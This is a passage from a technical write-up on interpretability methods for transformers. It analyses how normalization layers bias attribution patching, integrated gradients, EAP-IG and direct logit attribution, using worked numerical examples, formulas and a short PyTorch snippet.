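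| $(0,5)$ | remove $(6,0)$ | 1.25 | +1 | 0 | +1.44 |

Removing $(6,0)$ leaves $(0,8)$, and the metric drops from 7 to 5. The identity gives the same change, $1.25\times(-3)+0.25\times7=-2$. The frozen score gives a loss of 3, which is half again too large, because it omits the magnification of the remaining 8. The full gradient gives only about a quarter of the actual loss. Both scores have the right sign, but the frozen score is closer.

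Removing $(0,8)$ also leaves a metric of 5, but here the full gradient has the wrong sign because it measures only the slope at the starting point. Shrinking the 8 by 1% does raise the metric, by about 0.005. The metric keeps rising until the 8 has shrunk to 6, where it peaks at 7.07, and then falls to 5 as the rest is removed.

More generally, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as a curvature term, $\frac12\delta^\top H\delta$, plus a smaller remainder, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For this one layer the curvature term is

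$$-aF-\frac{f(x)}{2}\,(b-3a^2),\qquad a=\frac{x\cdot\delta}{|x|^2},\quad b=\frac{|\delta|^2}{|x|^2}.$$

Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score. A value near 1 means that curvature can change the estimate's size or sign. For the removal of $(0,8)$, the curvature term is −0.50 and the estimate is 0.48, so the score is 1.04 and would flag the estimate as unreliable. Adding the correction gives −0.02, which has the right sign but is still far from the exact effect of −2. Removing a component of length 8 from a vector of length 10 is too large a change for a second-order expansion at one point. For large patches, they split the change into several steps and correct each one.

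The vector $(3,4)$ is half of $x$. Removing it halves the length of $x$ but keeps its direction, so the metric doesn't change. The full gradient correctly gives a score of 0, while the frozen score wrongly predicts a drop of 3.5. The full score is also correct, and the frozen score wrong, for removing any other fraction of $x$ short of all of it. Removing all of $x$ sends the metric to zero, so the frozen score of −7 is correct and the full score of 0 is wrong. The small constant $\epsilon$ makes this drop steep but continuous. For a vector with a mean square of 1 and PyTorch's default $\epsilon$, removing 99% of the vector lowers the metric by about 5%, and removing the last 1% brings it to zero.

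Replacing $x$ with $(-6,8)$ leaves the length at 10, so the frozen score equals the exact effect. The full-gradient score is less than a sixth of that effect.

In the last row, the metric does not depend directly on the first entry. The 6 lowers the metric only by increasing the factor that divides the 8, so removing it raises the metric from 4 to 5. The frozen score for the 6 is zero, while the full gradient has the right sign but overestimates the size of the effect by 44%.

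### Replacing the whole stream vector

Suppose a patch replaces $x$ with the vector $x'$ from another prompt, $x'$ has the same length, and the angle between them is $\theta$. The frozen score is exact. For the full gradient, $x\cdot\delta/|x|^2=\cos\theta-1$, so

$$\text{full score}=\text{exact effect}+f(x)(1-\cos\theta).$$

In the example, $\cos\theta=0.28$ and the error is $7\times0.72=5.04$. The cause is the projection in the Jacobian, which removes the part of $x'$ that lies along $x$. That part helps determine the new output, and it is large whenever the two vectors are similar. (The projection also removes all of $x$ from the change, and when $x'=x$ the two omissions cancel.)

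Real stream vectors rarely have exactly equal lengths. Write $r=|x'|/|x|$. You can compare the approximations without choosing a metric by measuring the distance from each predicted normalized vector to the true one. For the frozen scale the distance is $|r-1|$. For the full gradient it is

$$\sqrt{(1-\cos\theta)^2+(r-1)^2\sin^2\theta}.$$

A little algebra shows that the frozen scale is closer when

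$$|r-1|\,|\cos\theta|<1-\cos\theta.$$

When the cosine between $x$ and $x'$ is 0.5, freezing the norm gives the smaller error for any $x'$ less than twice as long as $x$. At 0.9 the lengths must agree to within about 11%, and at 0.99 to within about 1%. Freezing for whole-stream patches is therefore good advice when the vectors point in clearly different directions, but not when they are nearly parallel and differ slightly in length. A particular $w$ can still reverse the ranking, because the metric depends only on the error along $w$.

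### Removing one small component

Most attribution work scores parts of the stream rather than the whole. Suppose a component writes $c$, and assume for now that $c$ is orthogonal to everything else in $x$. Let $p=|c|^2/|x|^2$ be its share of the squared length, and let $k$ be its share of the metric, so that $w\cdot c/|x|=k\,f(x)$. The component supports the output if $k$ is positive and opposes it if $k$ is negative.

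Deleting $c$ leaves a squared length of $(1-p)|x|^2$, so $s=1/\sqrt{1-p}\approx1+p/2$. The frozen score is $-kf$. Putting these into the identity, and writing $f$ for $f(x)$, gives

$$\text{exact effect}\approx-kf+\frac p2(1-k)f.$$

The full score is $-kf+pf$. Subtracting the exact effect from each score and taking absolute values gives the leading errors:

$$\text{frozen: }\ \frac p2\,|f|\,|1-k|\qquad\qquad\text{full: }\ \frac p2\,|f|\,|1+k|.$$

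The frozen score is closer to the exact effect for a component that supports the output, because $|1-k|$ is then smaller than $|1+k|$, while the score with the derivative is closer for one that opposes it. If $k=1$, the frozen score is exact for a component of any size, because deleting the component takes the metric to zero, and rescaling zero leaves it at zero.

For a component with $k$ near zero, the exact effect is about halfway between the two scores. If the component is scaled by a factor $t$ that falls gradually from 1 to 0, the squared length at each $t$ is the rest's squared length plus $t^2|c|^2$. The full gradient uses the slope at $t=1$, where this curve is steepest, so it predicts twice the actual drop in squared length. The frozen gradient predicts no drop. The average of the two scores has a leading error of $\frac p2|k||f|$, which is smaller than that of either score when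 $k$ is between −½ and ½.

The same algebra shows when each score has the wrong sign. Deleting the component lowers the size of the metric only if $k$ is greater than $1-\sqrt{1-p}$, or roughly $p/2$. The frozen score changes sign at $k=0$ and the full score at $k=p$. So the frozen score has the wrong sign when $k$ is between 0 and about $p/2$, and the full score has the wrong sign when $k$ is between about $p/2$ and $p$. These ranges are narrow, but values of $k$ in or near them are not unusual. If all components are orthogonal, the $p$ values and the $k$ values each sum to 1, so the average $k$ equals the average $p$.

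The "Mary" and "John" example from the previous section falls right in this region. The component had an overlap of 5% with the stream and added 0.5 to the "Mary" logit. If it is orthogonal to the rest, $p=0.05$, $s\approx1.026$, and deleting it has these effects:

| Metric | Value | Frozen | Full | Exact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Mary" logit | 15 | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.123 |
| "John" logit | 12 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.312 |
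| "Mary" minus "John" | 3 | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.435 |

For the raw "Mary" logit, both scores are off by about 0.37, which is three times the effect. For the logit difference, the error is 0.065 with freezing and 0.085 without it. In this example, switching from the raw logit to the difference reduces the error far more than choosing the better gradient.

In the "Mary" row, the full score is slightly closer to the exact effect, even though the component supports the output. When $k$ is close to zero, the leading errors of the two scores are nearly equal, so the next term in the expansion determines which score is closer. That term moves the crossover from $k=0$ to about $k=\frac34p$. The rule about supporting and opposing components is therefore reliable only when a component's share of the metric is well above its share of the squared length, or when it clearly opposes the output.

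### Components that point with or against the rest

The orthogonality assumption matters more than this correction. Let $q$ be the dot product of $c$ with the rest of the stream, divided by $|x|^2$. Without the assumption, deleting $c$ reduces the squared length by a fraction $p+2q$, and so the length by about $p/2+q$. The full gradient predicts a reduction of $p+q$, which is still only $p/2$ too large, while the frozen score omits the whole $p/2+q$.

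Because $q$ grows in proportion to the component's length and $p$ only with its square, a modest alignment is enough for $q$ to dominate. Take a component a tenth as long as the stream, so that $p=0.01$, and suppose it contributes nothing to the metric directly. These are the changes from deleting it, as percentages of the metric:

| Cosine with the rest | Frozen | Full | Exact |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
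| −0.2 | 0 | −1.0% | −1.5% |
| 0 | 0 | +1.0% | +0.5% |
| +0.2 | 0 | +3.0% | +2.5% |

The full gradient is clearly more accurate than the frozen score in the first and last rows. It is also more accurate at a cosine of +0.2, even if the component supplies 10% of the metric. The exact effect is then −7.7%, while the full gradient gives −7.1% and the frozen score gives −10%. The frozen score is more accurate when the component opposes the rest just enough to leave the length almost unchanged, and it is exact at $q=-p/2$.

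Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to, using Llama 3.1 70B and ten grade-school math problems. The cosine is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, then mostly negative until around the middle of the network, where it turns positive again. They interpret the negative values as layers erasing part of the stream. Layer outputs are also much smaller relative to the stream's norm in the second half of the network, except in the last few layers.

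These are averages for whole layers and for their attention and MLP parts, so individual heads could behave differently. The measurement also compares a layer's output with the stream at that depth, not with the final stream, which includes everything later layers add. Still, it is a reason not to assume orthogonality by default in a trained model. If the positive alignment in the later layers carries over to a component and the normalization layer that reads it, the derivative should predict the effect of deleting that component better than the rule based on $k$ suggests.

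### Nanda's argument about patch size

In 2023, Nanda guessed from geometry alone that LayerNorm matters little for small patches, such as one head's output, but ruins the estimate for large ones, such as a whole stream vector. Nanda reasoned that most of the stream's content is unrelated to the circuit under study, so a small patch should be nearly orthogonal to the stream vector.

For small patches, the calculation mostly agrees. If $\delta$ is orthogonal to $x$, the scale term is zero and the two scores are identical. Both then differ from the exact effect by about $\frac12|f||\delta|^2/|x|^2$, which is 0.5% of the metric when $|\delta|$ is a tenth of $|x|$.

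But the patch also has to be small in a second sense, because the scale term is proportional to the whole metric, while the frozen score depends only on what the patch does. With a logit of 15, the overlap of 0.004 that a random patch of this length typically has in GPT-2 Small produces a scale term of 0.06. That hardly matters for a head with an effect of 0.5 logits, but it is larger than the effect of a head that contributes 0.02.

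For whole-stream patches, the calculation supports freezing but also limits how much of the error the final normalization can explain. Nanda's two prompts are near mirror images, so suppose that replacing the last stream vector changes the logit difference from $-g$ to $+g$, and that the two vectors are equally long. The exact effect is $2g$, and the full-gradient score is $g(1+\cos\theta)$. If the cosine is 0.9, the score is only 5% too low, and even if the vectors are orthogonal it is half the exact effect. The final normalization alone can explain the poor estimates that Nanda measured late in the model only if the two streams point in quite different directions.

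Nanda's condition for freezing is that models don't use LayerNorm to compute anything meaningful, but he left open whether real models meet it. The best evidence comes from Baroni and colleagues, who replaced the varying scale with a fixed number in every normalization layer of all four GPT-2 models. After fine-tuning, the loss on a filtered text dataset was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model with LayerNorm, so GPT-2 can predict text nearly as well without a varying scale.

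This doesn't fully settle how the original models work. Removing all the layers at once damaged performance irreparably, so the researchers had to remove them one at a time and let the weights adapt. Fine-tuning for longer did not close the remaining gap. Some neurons in the original models also act through the final scale.

Using Nanda's condition to choose a gradient is also a problem because an ablation's effect includes the term $(s-1)f(x)$ whether or not the model uses the scale for anything. In the last row of the five-change table, deleting the 6 raises the metric by a quarter even if the 6 encodes something unrelated to the metric. Rushing and Nanda found a real case in Pythia-160M, a small language model, where setting one head in the last attention layer to zero can raise the correct token's logit even when the head directly supports that token. Only the final LayerNorm comes after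 this head, so the rescaling must cause the increase, and a frozen score would have the wrong sign.

They suspect that this kind of compensation is a side effect of ablation, not something the model learned to do. One of their suggestions is to freeze LayerNorm during the ablation. In that experiment $s=1$ by construction, and the frozen score is exact for this layer. So whether the model computes with the scale is relevant to which experiment is worth running. But if the ablation recomputes the scale, its effect includes the rescaling, and a score meant to predict that effect has to account for it.

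### Skipping the approximation

For a single normalization layer you don't have to choose between the two gradients at all. The new length follows from

$$|x+\delta|^2=|x|^2+2\,x\cdot\delta+|\delta|^2,$$

so the exact effect needs only dot products of vectors that an ordinary run already stores. With one candidate change per row of `delta`, the code is:

```python
# x, delta centered for LayerNorm; w includes the gain
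n2 = x @ x
overlap = delta @ x
f = w @ x / n2.sqrt()
frozen = delta @ w / n2.sqrt()
full = frozen - f * overlap / n2
s = (n2 / (n2 + 2 * overlap + delta.pow(2).sum(-1))).sqrt()
exact = s * frozen + (s - 1) * f
```

This gives the direct effect of every component on a logit, including the change in the final scale. It is equivalent to the direct-effect calculation of Baroni and colleagues. For a log-probability, you apply the identity to every logit and then take the softmax.

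You can use the same identity for an edge into a later component if you replace $w$ with the gradient at that component's normalized input. The calculation then handles the normalization at that input exactly and approximates only what comes after it.

The exact calculation for one layer doesn't extend easily to a whole network. A head in an early layer changes what later layers write, so the $\delta$ that arrives at a later normalization is unknown until you rerun the model. A backward pass avoids the rerun by using one set of slopes per layer, shared by all components. The exact slope depends on $\delta$, which differs between components, so no single set can be exact for all of them and gradient methods have to choose an approximation.

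If you care about only one change, exact slopes are possible. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, run a model twice, once on the original prompt and once with selected tokens masked, and replace each derivative with a slope that reproduces the difference between the two runs. Their rule for RMSNorm, in the notation used here, is

$$\text{exact effect}=\frac12\left(\frac1{|x|}+\frac1{|x+\delta|}\right)w\cdot\delta-\frac{2\,(w\cdot m)(m\cdot\delta)}{|x||x+\delta|\,(|x|+|x+\delta|)},$$

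where $m=x+\delta/2$ is the midpoint. The first part looks like a frozen score that averages the two inverse lengths, and the second looks like a scale term taken at the midpoint. For the removal of $(6,0)$ with $w=(5,5)$ they are −3.375 and +1.375, which add up to the correct −2.

With similar rules for the other operations, the tokens' scores add up exactly to the measured change in the model's output, but how that change is divided among tokens depends on a convention. When two factors of a product both change, Liang and colleagues split the interaction equally between them, though a different split would give the same total. The slopes also depend on the joint change, so a token's score may differ from the effect of masking that token alone.

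## Integrated gradients through a normalization layer

The full gradient fails on large changes because it uses the slope at a single point. Integrated gradients averages the full gradient over many points between a baseline and the input. Whether this helps at a normalization layer depends on the path. If the path starts from a vector of zeros, a sum with the usual number of steps can miss almost all of the layer's effect.

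### Completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For a model $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of the $i$-th input number is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The path is a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the scores have a property called completeness:

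$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i=F(x)-F(x').$$

This follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the dot product of the gradient and $x-x'$ is the rate at which $F$ changes as $\alpha$ increases, and integrating a rate gives the total change. The argument works for any smooth $F$, including one with normalization layers, but it requires the true gradient at every point.

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of points.

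### Scaling a vector down to zero

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for vision models and the zero embedding vector for text. If a vector enters a normalization layer and the baseline is zero, the path only rescales that vector, which the layer ignores. For RMSNorm without gain, and a vector with a root mean square of 1,

$$n(\alpha x)=\frac{\alpha x}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\epsilon}}.$$

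With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, the output has reached 95% of its final size at $\alpha=0.01$ and 99.95% at $\alpha=0.1$. As a fraction of the total change, the slope along the path is very nearly

$$g(\alpha)=\frac{\epsilon}{(\alpha^2+\epsilon)^{3/2}},$$

which is 316 at $\alpha=0$ and 0.00001 at $\alpha=1$. A right-endpoint sum with $n$ steps samples this slope at $1/n, 2/n,\dots,1$. With 50 steps, the first sample is at 0.02, where the slope is 1.20, so it contributes $1.20/50$, or 2.4% of the change. The other 49 samples add about 0.5%. With 10 steps the first sample is at 0.1, where the slope has already fallen to 0.01, and the whole sum comes to 0.12%.

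A left-endpoint sum, which samples $\alpha=0$ and leaves out $\alpha=1$, has the opposite problem:

| Steps | Right-endpoint sum | Left-endpoint sum |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.12% | 3,162% |
| 50 | 2.9% | 635% |
| 300 | 49% | 154% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 116% |

Both columns should be 100%. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps to get within 5% of the integral. That many steps isn't enough here with either sum.

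Mehri and colleagues prove the general result for LayerNorm without gain or bias. Their Proposition 5 shows that, for a fixed number of steps, the sum from a zero baseline goes to zero as $\epsilon$ does. Every sample point is a multiple of $x$, and at such a point the Jacobian removes everything along $x$ except a small part that vanishes with $\epsilon$. Each of the finitely many terms therefore goes to zero, and so does their sum.

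The exact integral does not vanish, because the limit and the integral can't be swapped. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the slope becomes a spike at $\alpha=0$ of height $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ and width about $\sqrt\epsilon$. Its area stays close to 1, but for small enough $\epsilon$ the spike fits between zero and the first sample. The proposition therefore depends on the right-endpoint grid, since a sum that includes $\alpha=0$ grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

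The spike's width depends on the ratio of $\epsilon$ to the vector's mean square. If the root mean square were 0.02 instead of 1, the spike would be about 0.16 wide, and 50 right-endpoint steps would recover about 94% of the change. So it's worth checking the size of the vectors before assuming that the steps will miss most of the change.

In a whole transformer, a coarse right-endpoint sum also misses only part of the change in output. If you scale a token's embedding toward zero in a pre-norm model that adds no position vectors to the residual stream, the first sublayer's output hardly changes until the embedding is tiny, because that sublayer receives a normalized copy. But the embedding's share of the stream shrinks, and later layers respond to that. The sum captures this response but misses the jump at the end of the path, when the first sublayer stops receiving the token. It roughly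 measures the effect of deleting the embedding from the stream while the first sublayer still receives it.

Mehri and colleagues measured how far the sum of integrated gradients scores was from the total it should equal in seven vision transformers, using 50 steps, a zero baseline and the logit of the predicted class. On 100 random images, the average error was 6.2, only a little better than the 8.3 from multiplying the input by a single gradient. They blame numerical instability and cite Proposition 5 to argue that a fixed number of steps can't avoid it. But the proposition covers only a LayerNorm by itself. If the position embeddings stay in place while the image is scaled to zero, the first normalization layer never receives a zero vector, and some of the error must come from elsewhere.

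### Two nonzero endpoints

A patch replaces one real activation with another, so the stream normally stays far from zero along the whole path. The same is true when you set one component to zero, because the rest of the stream remains. The slope then changes gradually, and the integral of the full gradient equals the exact effect of the patch:

$$\int_0^1\nabla f(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\,dt=f(x+\delta)-f(x).$$

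With $x=(6,8)$ and $w=(5,5)$ again, removing $(6,0)$ lowers the first entry, $u$, from 6 to 0. The metric is $5(u+8)/\sqrt{u^2+64}$, and integrating its full gradient over this change gives $5-7=-2$, the exact effect. Using the full gradient at the starting point alone gave an estimate of only −0.48.

Now detach the scale at every step. Each step still uses the current length, but the gradient ignores how that length changes. The result is

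$$-\int_0^6\frac{5}{\sqrt{u^2+64}}\,du=-5\ln 2\approx-3.47.$$

Integrating the frozen gradient gives −3.47, which is less accurate than the ordinary frozen score of −3. Taking more steps doesn't help, since −3.47 is already the exact integral of the wrong gradient.

The size of the error has a simple form. For a small movement $dx$, the true change in the metric is

$$df=\frac{w\cdot dx}{|x|}-f\,d(\ln|x|),$$

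and detaching the scale drops the second term. The detached integral is therefore too large by the integral of $f\,d(\ln|x|)$. Here the length falls from 10 to 8, which changes its logarithm by −0.223, and the metric averages 6.57 over that change. Their product is −1.47, exactly the gap between −3.47 and −2.

Using endpoints of equal length doesn't fix this, because the straight line between them passes through shorter vectors. For example, replacing $(6,8)$ with $(-6,8)$ changes the metric by $-6$. The one-point frozen score is also exactly $-6$, but the detached integral gives $-10\ln 2\approx-6.93$.

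Another way to freeze the scale is to store its value from the original run and use it at every step. A single layer then becomes linear, so the integral equals the one-point frozen score, −3. In a deeper network with stored scales, integrated gradients is still complete, but the scores add up to the change in the fixed-scale network's output, not the real network's.

The difference between the two kinds of freezing is largest with a zero baseline. For the vector with root mean square 1, using stored scales recovers the whole change with any number of steps. Adding `detach()` to the layer and then running integrated gradients gives about 2.9 times the change with 10 right-endpoint steps, 4.5 times with 50, and 6.4 times in the exact integral, because the gradient grows like $1/\alpha$ as the vector shrinks.

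Completeness also doesn't guarantee that each score is accurate when several components change together. Suppose the stream moves from $(6,8)$ to $(8,6)$, a different component supplies each entry, and the metric is 5 times the first normalized entry. The metric rises from 3 to 4. Integrated gradients assigns 0.503 of this increase to the first component and 0.497 to the second, for a total of 1. But changing either component alone raises the metric by 0.536. The scores are shares of a joint change, and no scores could both add up to 1 and match the two separate effects.

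If you only need the total, you don't need gradients. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) follows the stream at one token position from layer to layer, starting from its average over the sequence. At each stage, the final normalization and the softmax convert the vector into a probability for the target token. The integral over each segment is the difference between the probabilities at its ends, so the layers' scores add up exactly to the total change without freezing anything. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Nguyen got the same total with 4 steps as with 64, while the gradient-based sum had an error of order $1/m$ for $m$ steps. The method assigns scores to whole layers, not to the heads inside them, and it leaves out a layer's effects through later attention and MLP layers.

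### Paths in circuit discovery

The best-known use of integrated gradients for circuits is EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues built from edge attribution patching. It needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one. Let $e$ and $e'$ be their token embeddings, and let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the outputs of an earlier component $u$ on the two prompts. With $L$ as the loss (usually minus the metric), the score of the edge from $u$ to a later component $v$ is

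$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{\partial L\big(e'+\tfrac km(e-e')\big)}{\partial z_v}.$$

Each step feeds a blend of the two prompts' embeddings into the model and recomputes everything after them. The method then averages the gradient at $v$'s input over the steps and multiplies it by the difference between $u$'s outputs on the two real prompts. With $m=1$, this is ordinary edge attribution patching.

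In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) define the integration path in activation space. They split activations into features with sparse autoencoders and interpolate between a feature's clean value and its replacement, recomputing the downstream model at each of ten points along the path.

According to their published formulas, both methods keep the derivative of the normalization scale. Hanna and colleagues define $v$'s input as the plain sum of the outputs that feed into it, so the gradient with respect to that input also passes back through the normalization layer at $v$'s entrance. Marks and colleagues use PyTorch's automatic differentiation and stop gradients only for the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

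The choice of path determines what the scores add up to. In the method of Marks and colleagues, the activation moves in a straight line, so with enough steps the score for replacing one activation equals the exact patch effect. In EAP-IG only the embeddings do. An internal activation $h(\alpha)$ follows a curve, and the true change in the loss is

$$\int_0^1\nabla L(h(\alpha))\cdot h'(\alpha)\,d\alpha,$$

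where $h'(\alpha)$ is its velocity along the path. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total movement instead. The two agree if $h$ moves at a constant velocity, which normalization and attention generally prevent. EAP-IG's edge scores therefore have no completeness guarantee, even with the full gradient and unlimited steps.

The blended run also changes the whole stream, while patching one edge leaves the others clean. EAP-IG therefore averages over normalization scales that a single-edge patch would never produce. This makes it a less natural estimate of single-edge ablations than its name suggests, and Hanna and colleagues found that its edge rankings tend to match activation patching less well than those of the one-point method.

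### Steps and cost

EAP-IG needs few integration steps. Hanna and colleagues tried from 2 to 50 on three tasks, found similar results with any number above 2, and settled on 5. They suggest this may be because good circuits don't require an accurate integral, or because a clean and a corrupted prompt produce similar activations, unlike an ordinary image and a black one.

The normalization layer supports their second explanation. For the removal of $(6,0)$, five full-gradient steps that include the clean end but not the other, as in EAP-IG, give −1.68. This is 16% short of the exact −2, whereas 50 right-endpoint steps from a zero baseline missed 97% of the change. Averaging the gradients at the two ends gives −2.12, which is closer than the five-step sum. Hanna and colleagues also averaged the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts, and EAP-IG beat this shortcut on only one of six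 tasks.

Integrating along a separate path for each activation takes more compute. EAP-IG scores every edge with five forward and backward passes. Marks and colleagues can share passes among activations that don't depend on one another, but they need a new set for each stage of the model, so compute grows with depth as well as with the number of steps. Zhang and Wang integrate separately for every attention head, using ten backward passes per head and prompt. They estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task for an 8-billion-parameter model.

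Sharing passes also changes what the scores mean. If all the features at one point in the residual stream move together, each score is a share of their joint effect, as in the $(6,8)$ to $(8,6)$ example.

A zero baseline can also arise here, because Marks and colleagues replace activations with zero when they have only one prompt. If every feature and the reconstruction error at a residual-stream position go to zero together, only the autoencoder's bias vector is left. Their ten sample points include that end of the path. The shorter the bias vector is relative to the residual stream, the larger the gradient at that point can be, and the more that point can dominate the average.

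### Curved paths and other baselines

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that many steps on a straight path are wasted. For one edge in GPT-2 on an indirect-object task like Nanda's, they found gradients close to zero over the first and last fifths of EAP-IG's path. Their method instead moves the activation by gradient descent on the squared difference between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation. They report more faithful circuits. The near-zero gradients could come from normalization, but also from the softmax or other parts of the model.

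Normalization does affect where such a path can go. If the stream vector feeds only into the final normalization layer, the full gradient is orthogonal to that vector, so every gradient step makes it longer. EAP-GP takes steps of length 1, so five steps from a vector of length 10 produce a vector of length $\sqrt{105}\approx10.25$, and the path can't reach a corrupted vector of length 8. It can still approach the corrupted vector's direction, and the layer uses only the direction.

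The EAP-GP score then multiplies the total activation difference by the average gradient on this curved path. Completeness would require multiplying each gradient by the step taken at that point, so these scores need not add up to the change in the loss either.

*LIG* (2026) compares baselines for scoring how tokens influence one another within a layer. One is the zero vector. Another is the vector of the token whose output is being studied. This second baseline avoids a path to zero, but it makes that token's score for itself zero because its vector never changes. *LIG* therefore takes the self-score from the zero baseline and rescales it by the ratio of the other tokens' total scores under the two baselines. The self-score can still be affected by the spike near zero if its path crosses a normalization layer.

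Scores also vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compared one-point edge attribution patching with exact edge ablation and found that the attribution patching scores vary more relative to their average. The scale term may contribute to this, because it is proportional to the current value of the metric, which differs between prompts even when an edge does the same thing in each. However, their comparison doesn't isolate the scale term's effect. Repeating the measurement with the scale frozen would show how much of the extra variation comes from normalization.

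## Effects that pass through the final normalization scale

A frozen-scale score is easiest to check at the last normalization layer of a trained transformer. The only step after it is the unembedding, a fixed matrix that turns the normalized vector into logits, so one can compute the exact direct effect of any component and compare the score with it.

### The error of direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is the frozen-scale score at this layer. Baroni and colleagues compared it with the exact direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of The Pile, a large text collection. The metric was the logit of the correct next token. They summarized the error as

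$$\frac{\sum_i|\mathrm{DLA}_i-\mathrm{DE}_i|}{\sum_i|\mathrm{DE}_i|},$$

where DLA is the attribution and DE the exact direct effect. In the original model the error was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%, so the average error was about half as large as the average effect.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the error was 58%, with an interval from 39% to 75%. The two intervals overlap so much that fine-tuning may have made no difference. In a third copy, fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the error was necessarily 0%, because its last layer is linear and the two calculations are therefore the same.

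The 49% figure depends heavily on using a raw logit as the metric. The frozen score's error grows with the metric, so a large logit produces a large error even when the head has little effect. In the earlier example with a "Mary" logit of 15 and a "John" logit of 12, the error was three times the actual effect for the raw "Mary" logit but only 15% of the effect for the difference between the two logits. Baroni and colleagues' formula also doesn't subtract the average logit, so part of the 49% may come from an equal shift in every token's logit, which doesn't affect the model's predictions.

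The experiment did not include the full-gradient score, so it doesn't show that including the derivative would help. According to the one-layer formulas, the full gradient would do clearly better only if many heads point along the rest of the stream or against the output.

### How to make a GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The model with zero error comes from fine-tuning GPT-2 to work without LayerNorm. Heimersheim first did this with GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to the three larger GPT-2 models. They remove the LayerNorm layers one at a time, fixing each layer's scale at its average over the tokens in a batch.

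The schedule for GPT-2 Small removes the first normalization layer in front of an MLP at step 20 and the others at two-step intervals. It then removes the layers that feed the attention queries and keys, followed by those that feed the values. It removes the final normalization last, at step 104, and training continues to step 300, for a total of about 157 million tokens at 524,288 per step. An extra loss term pushes the final normalization scale toward the same value at every token position, because large differences between positions can destabilize training once normalization no longer evens them out.

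The resulting model therefore differs from the original model with its scale frozen. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the vector at the first token position grows to a length of about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stays between roughly 300 and 500 in the version without it. You can use models without LayerNorm to test whether an effect needs a varying scale, but a component's score in one of them may differ from its score in the original.

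In the 2025 version of their paper, Baroni and colleagues inferred that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they conclude only that these models can perform comparably without it.

A newer method, from *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026), fades the varying scale out of all the chosen layers together during training, but keeps the final normalization by default. Without it, the cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss for next-token prediction) can fall just because the final vector gets longer, since longer vectors mean larger logits and more confident predictions. With the final normalization in place, the gradient has no component along that vector, so lengthening it does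 not lower the loss. In models of 1 to 30 million parameters trained on simple stories, fading out only the internal layers' scales raised the validation loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. Such a model would be convenient for attribution because the effect of its only remaining normalization scale has a closed form.

### Self-repair through the scale

When a component is removed, later parts of the model often make up for some of the loss, so the output changes by less than the component's direct contribution. This is called self-repair. For an attention head, Rushing and Nanda measure it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution, calculated with the original normalization scale. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

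They had expected attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of it. But the final normalization repairs too, by magnifying what is left, even with every later component held fixed. In the notation of the one-layer identity, where $F$ is the frozen score, $f$ the logit before the ablation and $s$ the old scale divided by the new one, the self-repair from the scale alone is

$$(s-1)(f+F).$$

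With a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5 and $s=1.02$, this comes to 0.29, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Ablating a head tends to shorten the residual stream vector, mainly because the head's output tends to align with the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this alignment is strongest where the head strongly predicts the right token, since other components are probably predicting it too. They tested one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M on a million tokens of The Pile and kept the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The final normalization scale fell on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation), on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

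Zero ablation can be especially distorting. For another head in the same layer, it reduced the norm of the residual stream by around 5%, which is enough to raise a logit of 15 by about 0.8. For one head in GPT-2 Small, however, all three kinds of ablation changed the scale by similar amounts.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several models by resampling, again on the top 2% of tokens for each head, with the average logit subtracted. On each token, they divided the self-repair due to the scale by the head's original direct effect and capped the fraction between 0 and 100%. The average was around 30% in many layers. This is the best-known number from the work, and it is easy to misread because the paper elsewhere describes it as a share of all self-repair rather than of the head's direct effect.

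Capping also obscures how much the repair varies across tokens. If the scale repaired 300% of the direct effect on three tokens in ten and nothing on the rest, the capped average would be 30%, the same as if it repaired 30% on every token. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this and treat their average as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. Their average also can't be compared directly with the 49% from GPT-2 Small, which was measured on raw logits, with deletion, over all tokens.

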